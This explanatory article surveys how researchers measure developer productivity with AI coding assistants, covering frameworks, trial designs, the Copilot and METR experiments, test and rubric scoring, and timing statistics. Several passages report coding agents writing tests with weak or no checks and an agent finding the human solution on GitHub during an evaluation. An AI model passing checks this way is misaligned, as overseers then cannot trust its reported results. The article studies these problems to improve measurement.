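# Measuring Developer Productivity with AI Coding Assistants

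## What counts as productivity when developers use AI

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write, change or explain code. Measuring its effect on productivity means finding out whether developers get more done with it than without it. Researchers and companies have studied this with timed experiments, surveys and records from company systems, and their results disagree. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of this literature, cites one study that found large time savings, one that found no significant saving in some phases of the work, and one in which developers became slower. The results differ partly because the tools, tasks and people differ, and partly because researchers use "productivity" to mean quite different quantities.

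### How developers use an assistant

Developers use AI assistants through completion, chat or agents, and many products offer all three. With completion, the assistant proposes the next few lines while the developer types, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores them. In a chat, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or code. An agent takes on a whole task, editing files, running commands and reacting to errors while the developer supervises or does other work. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as command-line development agents.

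A *task* is a piece of work with a specific goal, such as fixing a bug or adding a search box. A *test* is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the actual result with the expected one. For example, a test for a shop's discount rule might check that 10% off 50 euros gives 45 euros. A *pull request* is a proposed change that a developer or an agent submits for review. Once the reviewers approve it, someone merges it into the project.

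Every week, the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests written entirely by agents, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), so agents clearly do a lot of work there. Pull requests are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how large the changes are, how long people spend specifying and reviewing them, or what they are worth to Stripe's customers.

### Output per unit of input

The common economic definition of productivity, which the OECD uses in its international statistics, is the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs such as labor and capital. *Defining Productivity in Software Engineering* (Wagner and Deissenboeck, 2019) applies this ratio to software, with the effort of developing and changing a program as the input and the program's value to its users or customers as the output.

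Input used to be easier to measure than output, but agents have complicated it. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, the agent runs for forty minutes, and the developer spends ten minutes reviewing the result. A researcher could count the input as fifteen minutes of human attention or fifty-five minutes of elapsed time, plus the price of running the model. The agent looks better or worse depending on which of these the researcher divides the output by.

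Output is even harder to measure. A factory can count the identical units it makes. Developers rarely build the same thing twice, because copying a finished program takes almost no effort, and the things they build vary greatly in value. The teaching chapter *Defining Productivity* points out that a ten-line repair may matter more than a thousand-line feature. A decision that a developer makes today may also affect the number of defects six months later.

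Engineers have looked for a standard unit of productivity for decades. Lines of code were the classic choice, but they don't compare well across programming languages. In 1979 Albrecht introduced function points, which measure the functionality in a system's specification, regardless of the code's length. Teams that plan in short cycles often estimate the size of each piece of work in "story points" and add up the points they finish per cycle. Wagner and Deissenboeck warn that developers may inflate the points and avoid small pieces of work when managers treat that sum as a productivity score.

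Their own proposal starts from the purpose of the software. One imagines the ideal features and quality for that purpose, and the hours that well-trained people in a supportive environment would have needed to produce them. Effectiveness is how close the real product comes to the ideal one, efficiency is how the real effort compares with the ideal, and a team is productive only if it achieves both. These definitions clarify the terms, but they do not give researchers a number, because nobody can observe the ideal effort.

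Two measures of productivity can give opposite results for the same work. In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project began requiring programmers to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the project's graphics software, and the new version was six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010) recounts that he entered "-2000" on the form. His week's output was negative when measured by lines of code, but excellent when measured by the program's speed. AI assistants expose the opposite weakness of counting lines, because they produce code so easily that the count can rise without benefiting anyone.

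The line count lacks *construct validity*. A measure has construct validity if changes in it reliably reflect changes in what one wants to measure. *Defining Productivity* lists common stand-ins for productivity and how each one fails: a count of merged pull requests rewards trivial ones, and a count of closed bug reports rewards closing them without fixing the bug. Such failures get worse when people know that managers will judge them by the number, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Participants in a two-hour experiment have less reason than employees to game a count, but a poor stand-in is misleading there too.

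### Correctness, efficiency and satisfaction

Nobody can measure value directly, so experimenters record narrower measures. A convenient set comes from the usability standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use.

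*Effectiveness* is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". In a coding study, this means correctness, or how far the finished code does what the task required. A developer who builds three of four requested functions without a fault has done accurate but incomplete work, so researchers need a rule for scoring such cases.

*Efficiency* means "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where the resources may be time, human effort, money or materials. Time alone therefore does not measure efficiency, since a developer who hands in broken code after ten minutes has worked quickly but achieved little.

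*Satisfaction* is the extent to which the user's physical, mental and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. Because satisfaction depends partly on expectations, two developers can have the same experience with an assistant and rate it differently in a survey if one expected more.

ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not a property of the product. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings, and a change in any of these can change the outcome. A finding from an experiment in which students solve short exercises with a chat assistant therefore may not hold for a senior engineer who supervises agents in a large, old code base.

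### SPACE and developer experience

The usability standard suits one person using one tool, but teams write most software, and an assistant that saves its user an hour may add an hour of review for a colleague. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a broader framework with five dimensions, abbreviated in the name SPACE. The framework has since become a common reference point.

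| Dimension | What it covers | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled, healthy and happy developers are | Survey ratings, signs of burnout |
| Performance | The outcome of the work | Reliability, absence of bugs, use by customers |
| Activity | Counts of actions or outputs | Pull requests, code reviews, commits (saved changes) |
| Communication and collaboration | How people and teams work together | Quality of reviews, time a new member needs to settle in |
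| Efficiency and flow | Progress with few interruptions or delays | Handoffs between teams, waiting time, uninterrupted time |

The SPACE dimensions only partly overlap with the ISO terms. Satisfaction in ISO is about a tool, but in SPACE it extends to the job, the team and the culture. Correctness is part of performance, which also includes whether customers want the result.

Forsgren and colleagues recommend using measures from at least three of their framework's dimensions, including at least one measure of developers' own perceptions. A team that already counts commits learns little by also counting pull requests, because both measure activity. The researchers also recommend measures that are in tension, so that a team can see when one improves at the expense of another. They warn that too many measures confuse and demotivate people. The framework doesn't assign weights to its dimensions,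 so anyone who wants a single composite score has to choose the weights.

In the first two months of compulsory remote work at Microsoft during the pandemic in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, but 78% of developers reported feeling burned out, according to *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of the company's measurement system.

Houck and colleagues also object to the way managers extrapolate from coding speed. They put the writing of new code at about 15% of an average developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. The largest saving they cite is 56% of the time on certain coding tasks. Even on the generous assumption that this saving applies to all new code, the developer would gain roughly 8% of the day. If it also applied to testing and debugging, the gain would be 14–17%. Agents can take on more of the job than code completion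 could, so the maximum gain has probably risen, but managers still can't assume that the percentage of time saved on a coding task will be saved across the working week.

DevEx, short for developer experience, covers the conditions under which developers work. In *DevEx: What Actually Drives Productivity*, Noda, Storey and colleagues (2023) reduce these to feedback loops (how quickly tools and colleagues respond), cognitive load (how much mental effort a task takes) and flow state (absorbed, uninterrupted concentration). They advise companies to pair survey answers with system data, since code reviews that look fast in the logs may still interrupt a developer's concentration all day.

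Both frameworks predate the wide use of agents, and developers now mention concerns that fit them poorly. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) identified six factors in productivity from interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Four concern the work at hand: self-sufficiency, frustration and cognitive load, the rate of finished tasks, and ease of peer review. The other two, technical expertise and ownership of the work, develop over years. An assistant could speed up current tasks while its users slowly lose the skill to check them, and an experiment lasting an afternoon would not detect that loss. Eleven interviews at one bank cannot establish how common this concern is, but they give researchers something further to measure.

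### Experiments in plain words

Researchers cannot tell from even a good productivity measure alone why it changed. A team that merges 20% more pull requests after adopting an assistant may also have gained members or changed its planning. To isolate the assistant's effect, researchers need a comparison group that works without it.

In a *randomized controlled trial*, chance decides which people or tasks get the assistant. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, motivation and task difficulty, and even in ways the researchers never thought of. A difference in results then probably comes from the assistant. When developers choose for themselves whether to use the assistant, a *confounder* can produce the difference. For example, if the most experienced developers adopt it first, their experience may explain the better results.

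Researchers can compare work with and without AI in two ways. In a *between-participant design*, each person works in only one condition. Developers differ widely in speed, so a modest effect is easy to miss unless the study is large. In a *within-participant design*, each person works in both conditions, usually on different tasks. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in skill, but people warm up, get tired, or carry an idea from one task into the next. Researchers therefore vary the order and switch which tasks allow AI.

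A study's *outcome measure* is the quantity it records to represent productivity, such as minutes per task or tests passed. The *effect* is the difference in that quantity between the two conditions. Researchers can report the effect in ordinary units, such as ten minutes saved, or as a *standardized effect size*, *d*, which divides the difference by how much individual results typically vary. If the assistant saves ten minutes on average and completion times typically vary by about twenty minutes around their mean, *d* is 0.5. This puts minutes and test scores on a common scale, but the same ten-minute saving would give a *d* of 1 in a group whose times vary by only ten minutes.

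Another sample of developers would have given a somewhat different average. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many repeated studies it would contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Suppose a study estimates that an assistant saves ten minutes. If the interval runs from 2 to 18 minutes saved, there is good evidence of a saving, though its size is unclear. If it runs from 8 minutes lost to 28 minutes saved, the assistant might slow developers down, make no difference or save them a lot of time. Researchers would call that result "not statistically significant", which readers often mistake for proof that the assistant makes no difference.

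### What published studies measure

Wittig and colleagues examined how researchers have put all this into practice. They looked for studies from 2023 onward with data from human developers, and left out automated benchmarks and studies of students alone. Of the 45 papers they included, 27 were designed to study productivity, and the other 18 reported related outcomes that fit a SPACE dimension. They extracted each paper's "markers", their word for any way of making productivity or a related idea observable, such as a clock reading or a remark in an interview.

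The review found 187 distinct productivity markers after merging those with the same meaning. The median paper used five markers in each stage of the review, or six when the stages were pooled, so two papers on "productivity" can easily have no marker in common.

Even when studies measure the same aspect of productivity, their numbers may not be comparable. Time was the most common category, with 84 of 418 recorded uses. Researchers measured task completion time in seconds, minutes, hours or percentage changes, on rating scales and through interviews. Some timed whole tasks and others timed parts of tasks, in artificial or realistic settings. For pull requests, some recorded the time until approval and others the time until merging, which comes later.

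The papers that set out to study productivity concentrated on time, output and the code itself, and largely left out developers' well-being. Measures of well-being, such as stress and fatigue, appeared in only three papers, all in the broader, SPACE-based part of the review. An earlier review by Mohamed and colleagues, *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), also sorted studies by SPACE dimension. According to the summary of that review in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), about 90% of the studies covered at least two dimensions, but only 15% covered more than three.

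The papers reported circumstances just as unevenly. Wittig and colleagues use "confounder" broadly, for any factor that a paper discussed as an influence on a productivity result. They found 44 such factors, in 15 of the 27 productivity papers. A single paper accounted for 21 of them, and the median paper discussed one. Developer experience came up most often, in six papers, followed by experience with AI tools and task complexity, in four each. Junior developers tended to benefit more, results for senior developers conflicted, and gains tended to shrink as tasks became more complex. Few papers support each pattern, so these are leads for further study.

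Researchers usually reconcile scattered findings with a *meta-analysis*, which pools the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate. The studies must measure roughly the same thing and report results that can be converted to a common scale. Minutes on an assigned exercise, agreement with a survey statement and pull requests per week can't be meaningfully averaged. Wittig and colleagues judged a meta-analysis infeasible because study designs, tasks and measurements differed too much.

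Instead, they recorded only the direction of each result. Of 167 results in the productivity papers, 106 were positive, 38 neutral, 17 negative and 6 mixed. Results were more favorable for developers' perceptions than for objective measures. This tally counts a two-minute saving the same as a two-hour saving, and some papers contributed several results to it. The majority of positive results is therefore weak evidence of how much an assistant helps, and even weaker evidence for today's agents, because most of the papers predate them.

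## Choosing the tasks and scoring correctness

Before timing developers, researchers have to decide what they will work on and what counts as finishing it. Either decision can change how much an assistant appears to help, even when the developers and the assistant stay the same.

### Set exercises and developers' own work

In a set exercise, every participant solves the same problem from the same starting code. The researchers can write the tests in advance, and no group can look slower merely because its tasks were harder. Using the same task matters most in small studies, where random assignment may not divide hard tasks evenly between groups.

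Short exercises are less realistic than ordinary development work. *How to Be Wrong*, Third Bit's teaching text on measurement mistakes, points out that developers normally work in large code bases they did not write, interpret ambiguous requests and coordinate with colleagues. A short exercise removes all of this, and often the need to break a problem into steps. In *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) gave participants tasks already divided into small requirements. One participant remarked that real work rarely comes in a form that can simply be copied into an assistant.

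The researchers had divided the tasks because an AI assistant could complete the undivided ones entirely in their pilot. Even so, one participant copied the feature description into the tool, let it write most of the code and finished in just under four minutes, apparently without checking the result thoroughly. The assistants in that study used models from the GPT-3 family. Current agents can finish much larger exercises alone, so a short exercise may now measure little more than how quickly people hand it to the agent.

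The alternative is to let developers work on real issues from their own projects, as the AI evaluation organization METR did in a 2025 trial. This keeps the large code base, the project's standards and the developer's knowledge of both. But the tasks vary in difficulty, so researchers need many of them for the differences to average out. A feature that does not exist yet also has no ready-made tests, so the developer or a reviewer has to judge whether the work is done.

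Some researchers take a middle course and set exercises in existing code. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students extended a program they had not written, with and without the assistant. Others reuse finished tasks from a project's history, along with the original developer's tests. Many benchmarks for coding agents work this way, but the original solution is often public. METR excluded several runs from the experiment in its *Research Update* (2025) because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. A model may also have seen the solution in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this leakage as one reason the company dropped a benchmark built from real open-source issues. Human participants with an AI assistant could also benefit from leaked solutions.

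### The GitHub Copilot trial of 2022

The best-known experiment with a set exercise took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub made its assistant Copilot generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* and say that, to their knowledge, it was the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. At the time, Copilot only completed code, using a model that is now long obsolete.

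The researchers sent 166 offers to freelance developers on the platform Upwork, and 95 accepted. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to the Copilot group and 50 to the control group, which could still use web search and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

Every participant had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. The server, described in the instructions as a "toy," only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, such as the contents of a file or the error code 404 if the file was missing. It did not have to handle network traffic.

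Participants received a template with 12 tests that they could read but not alter. Whenever they uploaded their code, the system ran the tests and logged the time. The clock started when the system created a participant's copy of the template and stopped at the first submission that passed all 12 tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes.

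In each group, 35 people completed the task and the closing survey. They took 71.17 minutes on average with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without it, so the reduction was

(160.89 − 71.17) / 160.89 = 55.8%.

The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest saving to a nearly total one. The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but its confidence interval ran from 11 points lower to 25 points higher, so the trial could not establish whether Copilot helped more people finish.

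Peng and colleagues randomized 95 people but compared the times of only 70. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable on average, but not the people who finish. Suppose the five developers in each group would need 60, 80, 100, 120 and 240 minutes, and the assistant makes no difference to anyone's speed. If all five finish in the control group, their average is 120 minutes. If the slowest developer in the AI group gives up, the other four average 90 minutes. The researchers would then report a 25% time saving that came entirely from one developer dropping out.

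Missing participants can bias the estimated time saving in either direction. In the Copilot trial, 10 people are missing from the Copilot group and 15 from the control group. If the control group lost more of its slow developers, its true average was higher than 161 minutes and the trial understated the saving. If people gave up on Copilot after getting stuck on bad suggestions, the trial overstated it. One remedy is to rank everyone who gave up as slower than everyone who finished, then compare the medians of the full groups. This would have been possible because more than half of each group finished. Using the median would also have reduced the influence of four control participants who took over 300 minutes, although Peng and colleagues found that their result held without those four.

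The 55.8% figure was cited much more widely than the experiment justified. *Vibe Coding* reports that this figure became the most repeated productivity number in the literature it reviews, and that a later field experiment in three organizations found an effect roughly half as large. The trial is good evidence that an early completion tool greatly sped up one small, self-contained exercise for the freelancers who finished it, but it provides very little evidence about agents in 2026 or about work in a large code base.

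### What a passing test suite can miss

The Copilot trial counted a submission as correct only if it passed every test. This method takes little effort, holds every participant to the same standard, and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but it is only as accurate as the tests.

Participants who can see the tests can write code that handles only those tests. For example, a server could answer the 12 requests correctly and mishandle a thirteenth. Nothing in the trial's results suggests that participants did this deliberately, but they earned more by stopping as soon as the tests passed. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code.

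Hidden tests remove that temptation, but they can reject good work if they check for details that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how AI agents and experienced engineers audited SWE-Bench Pro, an agent benchmark that grades code with tests. The agent-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and the engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests required one particular implementation, and some enforced requirements that nobody could have inferred from the task. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

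The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the broken tasks that the best model passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Broken tasks can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones, so they can both lower and raise the pass rate.

Accepting code because it passes tests that the assistant wrote is even riskier. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, the tests had no explicit checks or only weak ones. A test without a check runs the code but passes almost regardless of what the code returns.

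Running new tests on the original, unrepaired code catches many empty ones, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the repair. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, requires the agent's new tests to fail on that code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Researchers could apply the same check to tests that human participants submit.

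### Partial credit and ceiling effects

All-or-nothing scoring gives the same score to a developer who fails one of 12 tests and a developer who submits an empty file. Counting the tests passed or the requirements met preserves more information. In the student experiment with existing code, each test corresponded to one requirement, and students passed an average of 6.30 tests with Copilot and 4.20 without it. The researchers compared completion times for the first task because it was the only one that every student completed. This kept unfinished attempts from distorting the comparison but limited it to one task. Students took 34.9% less time on that task with Copilot.

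Weber and colleagues measured progress over a fixed period. They recruited 29 people and excluded five who had completed none of the tasks or had broken the rules, for example by opening ChatGPT in the condition without AI. The remaining 24 each worked in three conditions: with only a web browser, with Copilot's completions, and with a GPT-3 chatbot. In each condition they had about 15 minutes for a different Python task, such as analyzing a text or transforming a table of car production data. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which tool.

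With either assistant, participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute. The researchers divided by time because some people finished early and others ran over. Two participants finished a task with an assistant in about three to four minutes, and unusually fast times like these can raise an average rate considerably.

The 65% that Weber and colleagues report is an increase in the rate of completing requirements, so it isn't directly comparable to the 56% saving in time in the Copilot trial, although they consider the two a match. A 65% higher rate means that each requirement takes 1/1.65 of the original time, a saving of about 39%. A 55.8% saving in time means working about 2.3 times as fast, a 126% higher rate. Measured as a rate, the effect in the Copilot trial was roughly twice as large.

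Correctness did not differ detectably between the three conditions. This is weak evidence that the assistants left correctness unchanged, because about half the participants in each condition had a perfect score (14 without AI, 12 with completions and 13 with the chatbot) and could not have scored higher. This *ceiling effect* can hide a real difference between the tools. Researchers can avoid it by including requirements that few people will meet.

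Weber and colleagues divided the number of features a participant implemented correctly by the number that participant implemented. Someone who implemented two features, both correctly, would score 100%, while someone who implemented eight, seven of them correctly, would score 87.5%. In ISO's terms, the score covers accuracy but not completeness. Dividing by all the requested features would have covered both.

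Partial credit can make a useless program look nearly finished. Suppose a tool has to read a sales file, calculate ten totals and save a report. A version that does everything except save the report meets 11 of 12 requirements and scores 92%, even though the user never gets a report.

### Grading against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with rules for awarding points. It can cover qualities that tests rarely capture, such as whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. It can also prevent a high score for a broken program. In FrontierCode, the maintainers of open-source projects (the people who decide which changes to accept) mark some criteria as "blockers", meaning that they would refuse any change that failed them. In its simplest form, the scoring rule is

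score = 0 if any blocker fails; otherwise Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *pᵢ* is 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. With "saves the report" as a blocker, the sales tool's score falls from 92% to zero.

Choosing the blockers is a matter of judgment, and the result can be strict. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for only the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the other lines the old way. Users would have seen the same output, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would have separated the first line from the rest. A maintainer has good reason to care about that, but a researcher who wants to know whether the program works today might not.

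Rubrics therefore need testing before use. FrontierCode's task writers try to earn a passing score with lazy or deliberately wrong solutions, then write a valid but unusual solution to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which describes a benchmark that also combines partial credit with blockers, reports similar controls. The reference solution must score 1.0 and the untouched code must score 0, and nearly half the tasks include alternative, lazy or adversarial solutions that the grader must classify correctly. An experimenter with one exercise and 30 participants could prepare such controls in an afternoon or two.

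Changing the tasks and scoring criteria can alter the comparison between two assistants as well as their scores. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 17. The tasks are deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate how often the models succeed at everyday work.

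Human graders who know which developers used AI may also score their work differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience about how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For changes described as reorganizing code without altering its behavior, 52.3% said they were likely to accept a human's work, but only 19.7% an AI's. The true effect of the label is probably smaller, and Rahman and colleagues call the differences upper bounds, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. The survey also measured stated attitudes, not decisions about real code.

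Graders who are wary of AI code would give the AI group lower scores regardless of the code's quality, so researchers should hide which group wrote each submission. Removing names is not enough, because the code itself can reveal the group. In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, for instance, participants who had Copilot's completions submitted code with significantly more comments.

### Passing tests and getting merged

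Acceptance in code review comes closest to the standard professional developers have to meet. Two METR studies show how far it can differ from passing tests, though both used models that are now old. In the 2025 experiment, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It could not see the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions, and it passed all of them in 38% of its runs.

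METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, checking core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other code quality. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken per task on average. A researcher who stops the clock when the tests pass, as in the Copilot trial, does not measure this remaining work. The 26-minute estimate is rough because it rests on four pull requests and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

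In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years or months before. They were not told whether a human or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, or standards shift over time, so a rejection does not prove that the code is bad.

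METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the correction, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under automated tests, and roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

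The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer with an assistant would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. A productivity experiment should measure the time spent on those further attempts.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it examined. Many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested whether agents' performance fixes made programs faster. On the main workload, nine of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged brought no significant gain or made the program slower. A study that used merging as its only measure of correctness would have counted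 all nine as successes.

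## Measuring how long the work takes

Researchers who time work have to decide when to start and stop the clock and what to do about people who never finish, so timing involves judgment even though it looks more objective than a rubric or a survey. Now that developers run several agents at once, researchers also have to decide whether to time the person or the task. METR and Google ran trials with different tasks and timing methods, and reached opposite conclusions about whether AI saves time.

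### When the clock starts and stops

Before writing any code, a developer has to read the request, find the relevant part of the program and work out what needs to change. An assistant may shorten this stage, so timing a task from the first keystroke can miss part of the benefit.

The stopping point matters at least as much. Suppose a developer using AI submits a change after 40 minutes, then spends 30 minutes on fixes that a reviewer requested. Without AI, the same change takes 60 minutes plus 5 minutes of fixes. AI saves a third of the time if the clock stops at submission, but adds five minutes if it stops when the change is ready to merge.

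In METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers recorded how long they worked on each task before the pull request was ready for review, and how long they spent afterwards on requested changes and on conflicts with other people's code. The trial included both in its total, but only as active work, so time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The total excluded the reviewer's own time, so the trial could not detect whether AI-assisted changes took longer to review.

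Google's trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), relied on automatic logs to measure time. Timing started when a participant created a workspace for the task and stopped at the last recorded action in the code editor. It included time in the editor and in related tools, such as code search. A task was complete when all its tests passed, so the measured time excluded code review.

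### Self-reports, recordings and commits

Self-reports are easy to collect, and they can include work that a computer doesn't record, such as thinking through a design on a walk. But people round their times and forget interruptions. They also know whether they used AI, so their opinion of it may influence the time they report.

A screen recording doesn't depend on memory, but it's hard to tell from one whether a developer is thinking or has left the room. Recordings also take a lot of work to analyze, and developers may allow themselves fewer distractions when they know a researcher might watch.

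Commit timestamps are the easiest timing data to collect, because version control systems store them automatically. However, they don't show when the work began, and the gap between two commits may include lunch, meetings or a night's sleep. If a developer commits only once, at the end, there is no earlier timestamp to measure from. Timestamps are therefore more useful for finding out when work happened than how long it took. Becker and colleagues used the first commit to determine the month in which each task started, but not to calculate its duration.

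The researchers checked the self-reports by repeating their analysis with the total length of the screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, AI increased the time by 25% when measured from the recordings and by 24% when measured from the self-reports. Developers may still have misjudged individual tasks, but this is good evidence that they didn't systematically exaggerate their times in one condition.

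### Why analysts take logarithms

Task times are usually *skewed*. No task can take less than zero minutes, but a difficult bug can make one take five or ten times as long as usual, and a few such tasks can raise the average a lot.

MeasuringU's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* gives an example with six times: 45, 55, 62, 65, 75 and 135 seconds. Their ordinary mean is 73 seconds, although four of the six people took 65 seconds or less. An analyst can reduce the influence of the slowest person by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into seconds. This gives the *geometric mean*, here 68 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 to 101 seconds. The interval extends farther above the geometric mean than below it, as expected with skewed times.

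The median also limits the influence of extreme times, but it can be unreliable in small samples. In simulations with data from 61 large usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that the geometric mean estimated the center of the population with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median.

Logarithms also suit questions about percentages. Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 30 saves far less time than cutting one from eight hours to four, but both cuts reduce the natural logarithm of the time by 0.69. An analyst who compares average logarithms therefore gives the same weight to halving a short task and halving a long one.

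Comparing geometric means can be misleading when an assistant speeds up most tasks but badly delays a few. Imagine that four tasks take 60 minutes each without AI, and 30, 30, 30 and 180 minutes with it. The geometric mean falls from 60 to 47 minutes, an apparent saving of 22%, but the total time rises from 240 to 270 minutes. A company that pays by the hour would care about the total, so researchers should report ordinary means as well.

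### Tasks unfinished at the time limit

If a developer is still working when a 20-minute session ends, the researcher knows only that the task takes that person more than 20 minutes. Statisticians call such a time *right-censored*. Dropping these times can bias the comparison, as it may have done in the Copilot trial, and recording them as 20 minutes makes people look faster than they were.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard for supervising several coding agents. Each of 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, once with the dashboard and once without it. The developers could use AI both times, so the experiment measures the effect of the dashboard, not AI. With the dashboard, 14 developers finished all six tasks, compared with 8 without it.

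The size of the benefit depends on the outcome measure. The average number of completed pieces rose by 36%, from 4.19 to 5.69, while average time on task fell by 16%, from 16.3 to 13.8 minutes. The number completed per minute, which combines both improvements, rose by 63%. Among people who finished everything in both conditions, time fell by 22%. This comparison avoids censoring, but it covers at most half of the participants and leaves out everyone who finished only with the dashboard.

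*Survival analysis* makes use of unfinished attempts without inventing a finishing time for them. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive when the data end. Its most common form, the Cox model, describes the rate at which people who are still working finish at time *t*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*β* · AI),

where *h*₀(*t*) is the rate without AI, and AI is 1 for people with an assistant and 0 for the others. If exp(*β*) is 1.5, a developer with an assistant who hasn't finished yet is finishing at a rate 50% higher than a comparable developer without one. This is not the same as a 50% saving in time. Someone who runs out of time at minute 20 counts as unfinished up to that point and then leaves the calculation.

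*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) applied the model to the effort of reproducing published research. It treated a paper after a failed attempt as one that might be reproducible with more work, so the analysis still included the hours spent on that attempt.

Leaving out unfinished cases can even reverse a result. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examined which features of a line of code predict how long it stays in a program. Three-quarters of the lines were still there when the data ended. A Cox model that included these lines showed six effects. In an ordinary regression on only the removed lines, three of the six went in the opposite direction, though not significantly. One kind of statement disappeared sooner than others in the Cox model but seemed to last 77% longer in the regression.

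In its basic form, the Cox model assumes that the assistant changes the finishing rate by the same proportion throughout the task. This would be wrong for an agent that either solves a problem within five minutes or leads the developer astray for an hour. The model also assumes that when someone stops before finishing, the reason has nothing to do with how close they were to finishing. This holds when a fixed time limit ends the task, but not when people quit because they are stuck.

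### METR's 2025 trial

The METR trial tested whether AI speeds up experts on code they know well. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers by the hour, at $150, rather than by the task. A bonus for each finished task might have encouraged them to work faster, but also to split up their tasks or lower their standards.

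Each developer listed real issues from their own project, ideally ones that would take two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each issue, so AI couldn't influence what went on the list. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, taking an average of two hours per issue.

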